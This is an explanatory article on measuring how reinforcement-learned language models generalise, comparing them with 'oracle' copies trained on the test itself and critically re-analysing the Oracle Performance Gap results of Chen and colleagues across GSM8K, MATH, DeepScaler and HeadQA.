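# Measuring how reinforcement-learned language models generalise by comparing them with models trained on the test

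## What is a test-trained oracle, and why would anyone build one?

A test-trained oracle is a copy of a language model that researchers train on the questions of a test and then score on those same questions. They train a second copy of the same starting model in the usual way, on other questions, and give it the same test. The difference between the two scores indicates how much the second copy lost by not training on the test questions. Researchers make this comparison to study generalisation, which is how far a model's performance on its training examples carries over to new ones. They have used it mainly on models with a few billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and mainly to study reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and receives a reward for successful attempts.

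### Training data and test data

Machine learning developers have a limited stock of examples, which they usually split into a training set and a test set. They fit the model to the training set and keep the test set aside until the end, and only the score on the test set counts as a measure of quality. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes this as the "one simple trick" on which the field depends. A benchmark is a shared test of this kind, on which many developers compare their models. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the case for a new algorithm now rests largely on whether it beats the best earlier score on the relevant benchmark.

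A score on the training set would not do, because it flatters the model. The University of Edinburgh's *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a set of course notes, gives a simple case. Fit a sloping line and a flat line to the same points, and the sloping line can never come out worse on those points, even if they are pure noise, since it can always become flat. A more flexible model nearly always wins on the data that shaped it. The test set escapes this problem, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, a textbook chapter, explains: the finished model does not depend on which examples happened to land in the test set, so scoring it there is no harder than estimating an average from a sample. In symbols, if the test holds M questions x with correct answers y, and L is the error that the model f makes on one of them, then

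average test error = (1/M) × [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + L(y_M, f(x_M))].

On average, this equals the model's error on a fresh question from the same source as the M questions.

Statisticians call the source of the questions a distribution. It determines which topics, difficulties and wordings appear, and how often. Shuffling one pool of questions and splitting it into a training set and a test set gives both sets the same distribution, so the test is "in-distribution". A high score then supports a claim about further questions from that pool, but not about other kinds of questions, which are "out-of-distribution". The Edinburgh notes add that the assumption of a common source is usually wrong in practice, because the world changes after data collection stops.

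A model can do well on one kind of unfamiliar data and badly on another. *OraclePhys* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained a model of 8 billion parameters to read a description of a steel frame under a sideways load and rank the storeys by how much each deforms. All the training frames had three or four storeys. On frames of five or six storeys, the trained model named the most-deforming storey correctly 86% of the time, up from 25% before training. The researchers then tested it on problems about heat flowing through a plate, which they had designed to have the same underlying structure as the frame problems. Its accuracy fell to chance, although its answers still had the right format. The researchers could not have predicted these two results from the model's score on unseen three-storey frames.

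In practice, developers also set aside a third portion of the data, the validation set, and use it to choose among versions of a model. This keeps the test out of the choice, because even limited use of the test during development inflates the score. The Edinburgh notes describe a competitor on Kaggle, a site for data-prediction contests, who reached second place by repeatedly adjusting his method to a public leaderboard. When the organisers re-ranked everyone on a second, hidden test set, he dropped below one of the baselines they had supplied.

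### Learning from answers and learning from rewards

A language model is first pre-trained on a large body of text and then fine-tuned, that is, trained further on a narrower task. Two kinds of fine-tuning matter here.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate written answers. Each example consists of a question and an answer, which may be just the final result or a full worked solution. Training raises the probability that the model, given the question, produces that answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one).

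Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) shows the model only the question. The model writes an attempt, a program compares the final result with the correct one, and the attempt earns a reward, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The correct answer sits inside the checking program and never appears in the model's input. Lambert, in lecture slides on the subject, separates this from reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a trained "reward model" scores subjective quality; the learning algorithms are the same and only the source of the reward differs. Formally, as Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, write it, training seeks the parameters θ that maximise

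J(θ) = E[r(x, y)],

the average reward r over questions x from the training distribution and attempts y by the model itself. Their paper proves guarantees about how such a model will do on new questions, and the same-distribution condition returns there: the main theorem assumes independent draws from one distribution, and to say anything about another they need a sample of labelled questions from it.

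Most of the experiments with test-trained oracles use one RLVR algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). A single step runs as follows. The model receives a question and writes several attempts at it; Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, the main study of the oracle comparison, used five. The checker marks each one. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-TTRL*, write the result, known as the advantage, as

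Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose two of five attempts are right. The average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. The update then makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less. If all five are right, or all five wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards from that question have no effect on the parameters in that step. GRPO can therefore only reinforce solutions the model already finds some of the time, and a question the model never gets right contributes nothing, even if it comes from the test.

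The training objective usually contains a second term, the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The model in training writes some text, and the probabilities it assigns to that text are compared with those assigned by a frozen copy of the initial model. The more the two sets of probabilities differ, the larger the penalty. According to the RLHF Book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the penalty is meant to keep the model from drifting too far from its starting point. Chen and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.01 in their main runs.

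The usual measure of success is pass@1, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in a single attempt. Language models choose their words partly at random, so scores vary between runs, and researchers average over several. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drew 16 responses to each question in their main experiments, so a question with 12 correct responses counts as 0.75. Chen and colleagues ran each evaluation ten times and reported the mean with a 95% confidence interval.

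### Training on the test on purpose

The Edinburgh notes call training on the test set "one of the worst mistakes you can make in machine learning", and using the resulting score to advertise a model is cheating. The score no longer estimates how well the model would do on new questions. But a researcher who labels the score honestly can use it to show how well a given model and training method can do on these particular questions when nothing about them is hidden.

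In an invented example, a starting model answers 60% of a test correctly, and 70% after reinforcement learning on an ordinary training set. That 70% is hard to interpret alone. The model may get the other 30% wrong because it learned narrow habits from the training set that fail on new material, or because those questions are beyond what it can learn by this method from any data of the sort. Another copy of the starting model, the oracle, is then trained by the same method on the test questions themselves. If the oracle scores 72%, then on the face of it only two of the thirty missing points come from not having practised on the test, since the oracle is still missing the other 28. If it scores 95% instead, the test questions contain a good deal that the first model did not get from the training set, whether transferable skill or answers to memorise.

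The older way to look for such a loss is to compare one model's scores on its training and test sets. But the test score may also be lower because the test questions are harder. The oracle comparison scores two models on the same questions and changes only what they were trained on. Both models must start from the same base model, be trained with the same algorithm and settings, and be scored the same way.

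The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay recommends a milder version of this idea, which is to fine-tune every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them, so that all are equally prepared. Language models learn from huge crawls of the web, and nobody outside the developer can be sure how much of the test, or of material like it, a model has already seen. A weaker model may therefore score higher because it has seen more. A test-trained oracle takes preparation to its limit by training on the test itself, and it is compared with a differently prepared version of the same model rather than with other models.

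Zuo and colleagues built an oracle of this kind in April 2025 as a ceiling for their own method. They called it "RL (leakage)" and remarked that researchers rarely study the set-up because of the leak. Tan and colleagues later included an "RL leakage" run in a study of image generation. In October 2025 the preprint *Rethinking RL Evaluation* made the comparison a diagnostic in its own right and named the difference, as a fraction of the oracle's score, the Oracle Performance Gap. Chen and colleagues built oracles for both SFT and RLVR on four benchmarks. Three are public: MATH (competition mathematics), GSM8K (school word problems) and HeadQA (Spanish medical examinations). The fourth, DeepScaler, is their own collection of about 40,000 mathematics problems. The gap was close to zero for the models trained by reinforcement learning, which is why the method has drawn attention.

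### Three things that go by the name of oracle

A *test-trained oracle* is a model that is trained on the test questions and then tested on them. The word "oracle" also has other uses in this literature, and what a score means depends on which one is intended.

A *label oracle* is a source of correct answers or rewards, not a model being trained. Li and colleagues used engineering software that computes exactly how any steel frame deforms. For SFT, the software provided the correct ranking of storeys, and for GRPO it only scored the rankings that the model proposed. The training questions could come from any source, and in their experiments they did not come from the test.

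The method that Zuo and colleagues proposed trains on test questions without any label oracle. The model answers each question many times, the most frequent answer is treated as correct, and attempts that match it earn the reward. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, this raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) from 46.7% to 83.4%. Their "RL (leakage)" run used the same test questions but checked attempts against the true answers, and its learning curve was close to that of the majority-vote version. A model can therefore improve a great deal by training on test questions without being given the answers.

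A *target-trained oracle* is trained on examples from the distribution of interest and tested on different examples from that distribution, so memorised answers cannot help it. An experiment by Chen and colleagues illustrates the idea, though they do not use the term. They sorted mathematics problems into five levels of difficulty, trained a separate 3-billion-parameter model on each level, and tested every model on separate problems from all five levels. On the hardest problems, the starting model scored 22.5%, the model trained on the easiest level scored 32.5%, and the model trained on the hardest level, which serves as the target-trained oracle, scored 47.5%. Training on the easiest problems therefore raised the score by 10 points, compared with 25 points for training on the hardest. With 7-billion-parameter models, the corresponding scores were 50%, 50% and 52.5%, so the gains nearly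 disappeared. The researchers also used scores on the same test to choose which saved version of each model to keep, so the test problems were not entirely held out.

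## How is the gap to the oracle calculated, and how can it be read?

The Oracle Performance Gap (OPG) is the amount by which an ordinarily trained model falls short of the oracle, as a fraction of the oracle's score. Chen and colleagues define it separately for each training algorithm, because SFT and reinforcement learning produce different oracles. If P(M, D) is the pass@1 accuracy of model M on dataset D, then

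OPG = [P(M_test, D_test) − P(M_train, D_test)] / P(M_test, D_test).

Here D_test is the test, M_test is the oracle, and M_train is the ordinarily trained model. On GSM8K, the oracle with 3 billion parameters scored 87.98% and the ordinarily trained model scored 87.04%. Dividing the difference of 0.94 percentage points by 87.98 gives an OPG of 1.07%.

The ordinary generalisation gap, by contrast, compares one model's scores on two datasets:

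ordinary gap = P(M_train, D_train) − P(M_train, D_test).

*On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the same quantity with reward or loss in place of accuracy. Suppose a model scores 90% on its training questions and 75% on the test, so the ordinary gap is 15 points. If the oracle also scores 75%, the OPG is zero, and the 15 points probably reflect harder test questions rather than overfitting (habits that suit the training questions and fail elsewhere). If the oracle instead scores 90%, the OPG is 15/90, or 16.7%.

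The two gaps are closely related because an oracle's test score is also its training score. If a researcher splits one pool of questions at random into two equal halves, the oracle should on average do as well on the test half as the ordinary model does on the training half. The difference in points between the two models' test scores then equals, on average, the gap between the ordinary model's own training and test scores. The two gaps can differ when the training and test sets differ in difficulty or size. GSM8K's test set, for example, has only 1,319 of the benchmark's roughly 8,500 problems, so the oracle trains on far fewer questions than the ordinary model.

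Chen and colleagues give most results as OPG but use percentage points for DAPO, a second reinforcement learning algorithm, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. For example, DAPO's gap of 0.50 percentage points on GSM8K corresponds to an OPG of 0.58%.

*Tape* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning agents, expresses an agent's score as a percentage of the oracle's. An OPG of 1.07% would be 100 − 1.07 = 98.93 on this scale. The oracle in *Tape* is a planning program with a limited budget. According to *Tape*, these values are comparable only under matched conditions, and a value above 100 shows only that the agent beat that particular planner. The same cautions apply to the OPG, which is negative when the ordinarily trained model outscores the oracle.

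### Why a small percentage can be a large loss

The OPG divides by the oracle's whole score, most of which the model may have had before any fine-tuning. On GSM8K the 3-billion-parameter starting model already scored 83.02%. Training on the test raised that by 4.96 points, and ordinary training raised it by 4.02. A more telling figure is the share of gain recovered:

share = (ordinary score − starting score) / (oracle score − starting score).

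This gives 4.02/4.96, or 81%. The improvement from ordinary training was nearly a fifth smaller than the improvement from training on the test, although the OPG is only about 1%.

On HeadQA, the Spanish medical examinations, the 7-billion-parameter starting model scored 52.24%, the ordinarily trained model 75.20% and the oracle 75.60%. Ordinary training recovered 22.96 of the 23.36 points between the starting model and the oracle, or 98%. The OPG is 0.53%, half the GSM8K figure, but the unrecovered share is about an eleventh of that for GSM8K.

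The table shows these two cases and a third, from the DeepScaler collection. The table's "untrained OPG" column gives the OPG of a model that learned nothing, calculated by putting the starting model into the formula in place of the trained one.

| Test and model size | Start | Ordinary | Oracle | OPG | Untrained OPG | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 3B | 83.02 | 87.04 | 87.98 | 1.07% | 5.6% | 81% |
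| HeadQA, 7B | 52.24 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 0.53% | 30.9% | 98% |
| DeepScaler, 3B | 33.38 | 35.22 | 34.95 | −0.77% | 4.5% | 117% |

On GSM8K, then, a model could gain nothing from training and still have an OPG below 6%. This is close to what happened when Chen and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model on only a tenth of the GSM8K training set. It scored 82.95%, slightly below the starting model, and its OPG works out at 5.7%. On HeadQA the same failure would produce an OPG of about 31%. A reader who sees only an OPG cannot tell which of these scales applies. The conversion is

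1 − share = OPG × (oracle score / oracle gain),

and the factor in brackets is about 18 for GSM8K at 3 billion parameters and about 3 for HeadQA at 7 billion.

The share is also convenient because it stays the same whether one counts right or wrong answers, whereas the OPG changes. On GSM8K the oracle got 12.02% of questions wrong and the ordinary model 12.96%. The ordinary model therefore made about 8% more errors, which is much less reassuring than the OPG of 1.07% calculated from right answers.

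### When the oracle gains little

The share is unreliable when its denominator, the oracle's gain, is small. In the DeepScaler case, the oracle gained only 1.57 points over the starting model and ordinary training gained 1.84, so the share was 117%. Chen and colleagues report the oracle's score with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.91 points, which is more than half of its gain. The share would be 74% if the oracle's true average were at the top of that interval, and 279% if it were at the bottom. The data are therefore compatible with ordinary training doing substantially worse than training on the test, equally well, or better.

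The HeadQA figure is much steadier. Moving the ordinary model's score across its interval of ±0.66 points changes the share only from 95% to 101%. For GSM8K at 3 billion parameters, the same calculation gives 71% to 91%, so the 81% figure is rough, though still short of full recovery. These intervals cover only the variation from scoring the same trained models repeatedly, not the variation from retraining them.

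The share is undefined if the oracle scores the same as the starting model, and meaningless if it scores lower. Neither ratio can therefore replace the three scores it is calculated from.

### Earlier uses of a ceiling model

Comparing a model with one trained on the data of interest is older than language models. It comes from domain adaptation, the study of models that learn from one kind of data (the source domain) and are then used on another (the target domain). A typical example is a spam filter trained on many people's email and then used for a new user whose email looks different.

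Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification*, applied the idea to more than 340,000 Amazon reviews of 22 types of product. Their task was to classify reviews as positive or negative. Reviewers of kitchen appliances use words such as "sturdy", and reviewers of DVDs use words such as "thrilling", so a classifier trained on one product type may do badly on the other. The authors measured this with what they called the standard metric of the field, the transfer loss:

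transfer loss = error of the source-trained model on the target − error of a baseline trained on the target.

The baseline was a simple linear classifier trained on some of the target reviews and tested on others, so it was a target-trained oracle rather than a test-trained one. Glorot and colleagues found average transfer losses uninformative because the 22 product types differed greatly in difficulty, so they also calculated a "transfer ratio" by dividing the transfer error by the baseline's error. The OPG likewise divides by the ceiling model's result, but it uses accuracy instead of error.

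Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, had already explained where such losses come from. They proved an upper limit on the target error of any classifier h from a given family. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples grows, it reads

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d + λ.

The source error is how often h is wrong on the kind of data it learned from. The divergence d is based on how often two classifiers in the family disagree. This rate can differ between source and target examples, and d is twice the largest difference for any pair. Researchers can estimate d without labels by training a classifier to tell source examples from target examples. λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family can reach. For example, if the source error is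 5%, half of d is 10% and λ is 4%, the target error is at most 19%.

Each term corresponds to a different cause of failure. A large source error means that the model did not learn the task it was trained on. A large divergence means that the new data look different. A large λ means that no classifier in the family does well on both domains, and Ben-David and colleagues conclude that training on the source alone then cannot be expected to produce a good target model. The theorem concerns yes-or-no classification and does not carry over directly to models that write out solutions, but it still helps to interpret the gap to a test-trained oracle on a randomly split benchmark. Both halves of such a benchmark come from the same distribution, so the true divergence is zero, and a small gap is not evidence of how the model would handle a change of domain.

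The theory also has shortcomings that make a trained ceiling useful. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that λ cannot be estimated in the usual setting, where the target data have no labels. A large upper limit also does not guarantee failure, so *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (2021) derives a lower limit as well. Researchers who have labelled target data can train a model on them and measure the loss directly.

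The share of gain recovered has a close relative in a study from OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to know how well people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and they used a small model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. They first fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, with some mistakes. They then fine-tuned a large model on those imperfect labels. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, and called its score the "strong ceiling performance". They summarised the outcome as the performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes as

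PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

A value of 1 means that the large model did as well with the small model's labels as with correct ones, and 0 means that it did no better than the small model. When GPT-4 learned from a supervisor at the level of the much older GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. An added training term that favoured the large model's own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels, raised this to nearly 80%. When the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, the large model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

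The PGR and the share of gain recovered have the same form but measure different losses. Burns and colleagues varied the quality of the labels, and their floor is a smaller model's score. In the OPG experiments, the labels are always correct, the questions vary, and the floor is the same model's score before fine-tuning. Later work on the PGR still helps interpret the share. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) restates the PGR in terms of error and notes that it usually lies between 0 and 1, because the weakly supervised model usually performs between the floor and the ceiling. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives limits on the large model's error that depend mainly on the supervisor's own error and the training objective.

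### What a gap near zero can mean

Chen and colleagues interpret an OPG well above zero as a sign that the test poses a meaningful challenge, because it contains patterns or difficulties that a model could not easily infer from the training set. They interpret an OPG near or below zero as a sign of "structural redundancy", which they treat as a fault in the test. In their view, if training on the test brings no advantage, the test cannot separate real generalisation from simple pattern matching.

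But the OPG would also be zero if the test were sound and the model had generalised perfectly, because a model that learned everything it needed for this kind of problem from the training set would match the oracle. The formula includes only the two models' scores, not how they reached their answers. To choose between the two readings, researchers need other evidence, such as the same models' scores on altered questions.

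A test with a small OPG can still tell better models from worse. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the OPG was 0.00% with 3 billion parameters and −0.05% with 7 billion, yet the ordinarily trained models scored 64.62% and 74.04%. A small OPG is better evidence of a narrower limitation. If the oracle's score is the most that an algorithm can get out of a starting model, and ordinary training already reaches it, then a version of the algorithm that generalises better cannot show its advantage on that test.

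The gap also cannot be a property of the test alone. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the OPG on MATH was zero for reinforcement learning but 22.45% for SFT. Similarity between the training and test questions cannot by itself explain the zero, because that similarity would also have been present for SFT.

A large gap is also ambiguous. Imagine a test that asks for the results of 100 past coin tosses. An oracle that memorises them scores 100% and an ordinarily trained model scores about 50%, so the OPG is about 50%, even though the test involves no transferable skill. The SFT result on MATH is hard to interpret for a different reason. The starting model scored 62.20%, the SFT oracle 40.00%, and the model trained on worked solutions 31.02%, so the gap of 22.45% compares two models that fine-tuning made worse. The share formula gives a meaningless 140% here because its numerator and denominator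 are both negative.

What the gap means therefore depends on both its size and the size of the oracle's gain. In the table, "small" means small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

| Oracle's gain over the starting model | Gap near zero | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Ordinary training supplied nearly all that practice on the test supplied. The model may have learned a general skill, or the test may resemble the training set so closely that narrow habits suffice. Example: HeadQA, 7B, reinforcement learning. | Practice on the test supplied something that ordinary training did not: a skill missing from the training set, or memorised answers. |
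| Small | Neither kind of training changed the score much, so the comparison says little about generalisation. Example: DeepScaler, 3B, reinforcement learning. | Ordinary training lowered the score below the starting level. |
| Negative | Both kinds of training did similar harm. | Both kinds of training did harm, and ordinary training did more. Example: MATH, 3B, SFT. |

All of these readings rest on average scores, and two models can have the same average while solving different questions. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) covers a related problem, in which a model has seen test questions in earlier training and a method is meant to bring its scores back to those of a "clean" model that hasn't. Researchers had judged such methods by the difference between the two models' averages. Hou and colleagues instead sample many responses to each question, estimate each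 model's probability of solving it, and average the absolute differences between the two models. If the treated model is 20 points too high on half of the questions and 20 points too low on the other half, the difference between the averages is zero, but the average per-question difference is 20 points.

The same calculation would work for an ordinary model and its oracle, but noise affects it more because absolute differences can't cancel out, as chance differences tend to in a plain average. Two identical models that solve every question half of the time would show an average per-question difference of about 18 points if each made ten attempts per question, and about 8 points with fifty. To know how much of an observed difference is real, a researcher would have to compare it with the difference between two sets of runs of the same model.

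## What was found when models were trained by reinforcement learning on the test itself?

Training on the test gave the models almost no advantage over ordinary training. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* compares an ordinarily trained model with an oracle trained on the test in eight cases, using reinforcement learning for both. On average, the oracles scored 7.57 percentage points above the starting models, and the ordinarily trained models scored 7.34 points above them. Chen and colleagues published these figures in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, revising their October 2025 preprint. They also report much larger gaps for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). However, the contrast between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the SFT oracles scored below the starting models.

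### The design of the experiment

Chen and colleagues started from two models made by the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which have 3 and 7 billion parameters. "Instruct" means that Alibaba had already fine-tuned them to follow instructions, and both could solve most of GSM8K before the experiment began. For each size and each of the four benchmarks, the researchers compared six versions:

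- the starting model, without further training
- an SFT model that learned from the training questions and their bare final answers
- an SFT model that learned from the training questions and worked solutions, which another model had written
- an SFT oracle, which learned from the test questions
- a GRPO model that practised on the training questions
- a GRPO oracle that practised on the test questions

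The two GRPO models had the same settings: five passes through their questions, five attempts at each question per pass, and a limit of 4,096 tokens. The researchers kept the saved version of each model that did best on validation data and scored it on the official test.

The ordinarily trained model, however, got more training than the oracle, because the training sets are larger than the tests. On GSM8K, it learned from about 180,000 attempts and the oracle from about 33,000.

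### The gap under reinforcement learning

The table gives the final version's scores in per cent. The last column, the share of gain recovered, is calculated from them.

| Test | Size | Start | Ordinary | Oracle | OPG | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3B | 62.20 | 64.62 | 64.62 | 0.00% | 100% |
| MATH | 7B | 68.80 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05% | 101% |
| GSM8K | 3B | 83.02 | 87.04 | 87.98 | 1.07% | 81% |
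| GSM8K | 7B | 88.40 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.16% | 96% |
| DeepScaler | 3B | 33.38 | 35.22 | 34.95 | −0.77% | 117% |
| DeepScaler | 7B | 35.70 | 42.36 | 42.64 | 0.66% | 96% |
| HeadQA | 3B | 54.96 | 67.24 | 67.57 | 0.49% | 97% |
| HeadQA | 7B | 52.24 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 0.53% | 98% |

The OPG ranges from −0.77% to 1.07%. The confidence intervals of the two scores overlap in every case except GSM8K with the 3-billion-parameter model.

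The HeadQA rows are the most informative because the oracles gained 13 and 23 points there, and ordinary training matched nearly all of that improvement. The 7-billion-parameter runs on MATH and DeepScaler, where the oracles gained 5 and 7 points, are weaker evidence of the same result. In the 3-billion-parameter runs on those two datasets, the oracles gained less than 2.5 points, so a small gap between the oracles and ordinary training was almost guaranteed.

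The individual figures changed more between versions of the paper than the overall pattern did. In the October 2025 version, which does not mention repeated scoring, the OPGs ranged from −5.07% to 1.54%. The −5.07% was for the 7-billion-parameter model on DeepScaler, where ordinary training had apparently beaten training on the test by more than two points (44.73% against 42.57%). In the final version, the ordinary score is 42.36%, and the model trained on the test is slightly ahead. Most of the other gaps changed by less than one percentage point.

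### Training on less data

Chen and colleagues also trained models on 10%, 20% and 50% of each training set, because the difference in the number of questions might affect the comparison. They report that the OPG "remained consistently low across all sizes". The figures below, calculated from their scores, only partly support this.

| Test | Size | OPG with 10% of the training set | 20% | 50% | 100% |
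|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3B | 1.1% | −0.9% | −0.3% | 0.0% |
| MATH | 7B | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.3% | −0.1% |
| GSM8K | 3B | 5.7% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| GSM8K | 7B | 3.4% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepScaler | 3B | 2.4% | 6.5% | −2.3% | −0.8% |
| DeepScaler | 7B | 1.4% | 1.3% | −0.5% | 0.7% |
| HeadQA | 3B | 6.8% | 2.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| HeadQA | 7B | 3.5% | 3.6% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Average | | 3.1% | 2.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

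Half of the training set was enough to bring the average gap down to its final level. With a tenth or a fifth of it, the gap was about ten times as large. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on a tenth of the training set had a gap of 3.4%, which means it recovered only 10% of the oracle's gain.

In the 20% runs on GSM8K, the ordinarily trained model had roughly 1,400 problems, about as many as the test contains. It therefore had nearly as much practice as the oracle, assuming that the smaller runs also made five passes. With 3 billion parameters, the oracle was ahead by 4.05 points, and ordinary training achieved only 18% of the oracle's gain. With 7 billion, the oracle was ahead by 2.29 points, and ordinary training achieved 34% of its gain. On GSM8K, practising on a test problem raised the model's test score considerably more than practising on a training problem. Ordinary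 training caught up when it used the full training set because that has more than five times as many problems as the test.

The results on MATH look different. In the October 2025 version, the reinforcement learning scores on MATH are all multiples of 0.2%, as they would be on a test of 500 questions. If the test was that size, a tenth of the training set would contain somewhat more questions than the test, since MATH has 12,500 problems. Training on that tenth recovered 93% of the oracle's gain for the 7-billion-parameter model and 69% for the 3-billion-parameter model. The advantage of practising on the test, question for question, therefore seems to vary between benchmarks. The evidence is thin, because Chen and colleagues report one training run for each combination and the scores do not always rise with more data. On DeepScaler, for instance, the 3-billion-parameter model did worse with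 20% of the training set than with 10%, and fell below its starting score.

### The comparison with supervised fine-tuning

The gaps are far larger with SFT, from 4.66% to 36.04%. On their project page, Chen and colleagues call this gap "large and expected" and treat it as a sign that the tests really challenge SFT models to generalise, but no longer challenge models trained by reinforcement learning. The scores used to calculate the gaps make that interpretation doubtful.

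| Test | Size | Start | SFT on bare answers | SFT on worked solutions | SFT oracle | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3B | 62.20 | 17.20 | 31.02 | 40.00 | 22.45% |
| MATH | 7B | 68.80 | 23.60 | 42.00 | 64.20 | 34.58% |
| GSM8K | 3B | 83.02 | 16.83 | 64.82 | 68.05 | 4.75% |
| GSM8K | 7B | 88.40 | 19.71 | 75.36 | 79.04 | 4.66% |
| DeepScaler | 3B | 33.38 | 8.51 | 22.57 | 27.03 | 16.50% |
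| DeepScaler | 7B | 35.70 | 12.57 | 23.51 | 36.76 | 36.04% |
| HeadQA | 3B | 54.96 | 10.45 | 41.22 | 54.96 | 25.00% |
| HeadQA | 7B | 52.24 | 12.80 | 35.52 | 52.24 | 32.01% |

Chen and colleagues trained two ordinary SFT models for each oracle, and the result depends heavily on which one is used. Their OPG uses the model trained on worked solutions. If they had used the one trained on bare answers, the gaps would have been between 57% and 81%. The bare-answer models probably did so badly because they had learned to state a result without working it out first, so their scores are weak evidence of how well their mathematical or medical knowledge carries over to new questions.

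A more serious weakness is that five of the eight oracles scored below the starting model, one of them by 22 points, even though they were trained on the test questions. Only the 7-billion-parameter oracle on DeepScaler improved, by about one point. A model that had memorised the test would score close to 100%, so the oracles' scores cannot serve as a ceiling on what SFT could achieve.

The other two oracles, both on HeadQA, have the same scores as the starting models to the second decimal place. An average of ten partly random runs would be unlikely to match the starting score that closely at one model size, let alone both. A copying error is a likely explanation. The HeadQA rows are also missing from the SFT table in the October 2025 version. The other 18 SFT scores are identical in that version and the final one, although the reinforcement learning scores changed and the final version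 describes all its scores as averages of ten runs. Unless the earlier SFT scores were already averages, the researchers did not recalculate them.

The training settings may partly explain why the oracles were weak. Chen and colleagues used the same learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the parameters, for SFT and GRPO, and trained both for five passes. But SFT updated the model once per 512 examples, and GRPO once per 16. Five passes over GSM8K's 1,319 test problems therefore gave the SFT oracle about 13 to 15 updates and the GRPO oracle more than 400. If the MATH test has 500 questions, the SFT oracle received only about five updates there. It is surprising that the 3-billion-parameter model could lose 22 points in so few updates, and Chen and colleagues do not explain why it did.

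The unequal number of updates could produce an SFT gap by itself. On GSM8K, the model trained on worked solutions received about 70 updates, roughly five times as many as the oracle, and both scored below the starting model. If each update slightly lowered the score, the oracle would score higher because it received fewer updates, whichever questions it was trained on.

Other groups' results also suggest that these SFT scores depend heavily on the set-up. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 1,000 worked solutions from each of four collections in turn. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the collection. A different set of worked solutions could therefore have made the OPG of 22.45% on MATH much larger or much smaller.

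SFT can also do well when it gets more training. For *BeyondBench* (2025), a reasoning benchmark designed to resist contamination, researchers deliberately trained five models on benchmark data with SFT and with GRPO. The SFT runs made 20 passes over the data with an update every 32 examples, which would come to more than 800 updates for a set the size of GSM8K's test. SFT scored slightly higher than GRPO for all five models, with 57.4% against 56.2% for Qwen2.5-7B.

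Under the settings that Chen and colleagues chose, GRPO on ordinary training questions improved every model and SFT on the same benchmarks harmed every model, so GRPO is still the better choice under those settings. The results do not show that SFT memorises while reinforcement learning generalises, because the SFT oracles did not memorise the test either.

Work on contamination provides better evidence for such a difference. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) concerns models exposed to benchmark questions before fine-tuning. Both SFT and GRPO increased these models' advantage on the leaked benchmarks, but the two methods had different effects on related tests that had not leaked. After SFT, the contaminated models were better at GSM8K and at MBPP, a programming test, but no better at GSMPlus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, or at HumanEval, another programming test.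 The leak in these experiments came before fine-tuning, whereas an oracle is fine-tuned on the test questions. The results therefore make the claim about SFT more plausible but do not confirm the size of the SFT gap.

### Other algorithms, models and subjects

For the final version of their paper, Chen and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning comparison in several other settings. They replaced GRPO with DAPO, used a model from another company (Meta's Llama-3-8B), and added three tests outside mathematics. HotpotQA contains questions that require combining facts from several documents, MedQA contains medical examination questions, and LogiQA tests logical reasoning. The table shows the DAPO gaps converted from percentage points to OPG.

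| Test | Setting | Ordinary | Oracle | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | DAPO | 86.40 | 86.90 | 0.58% |
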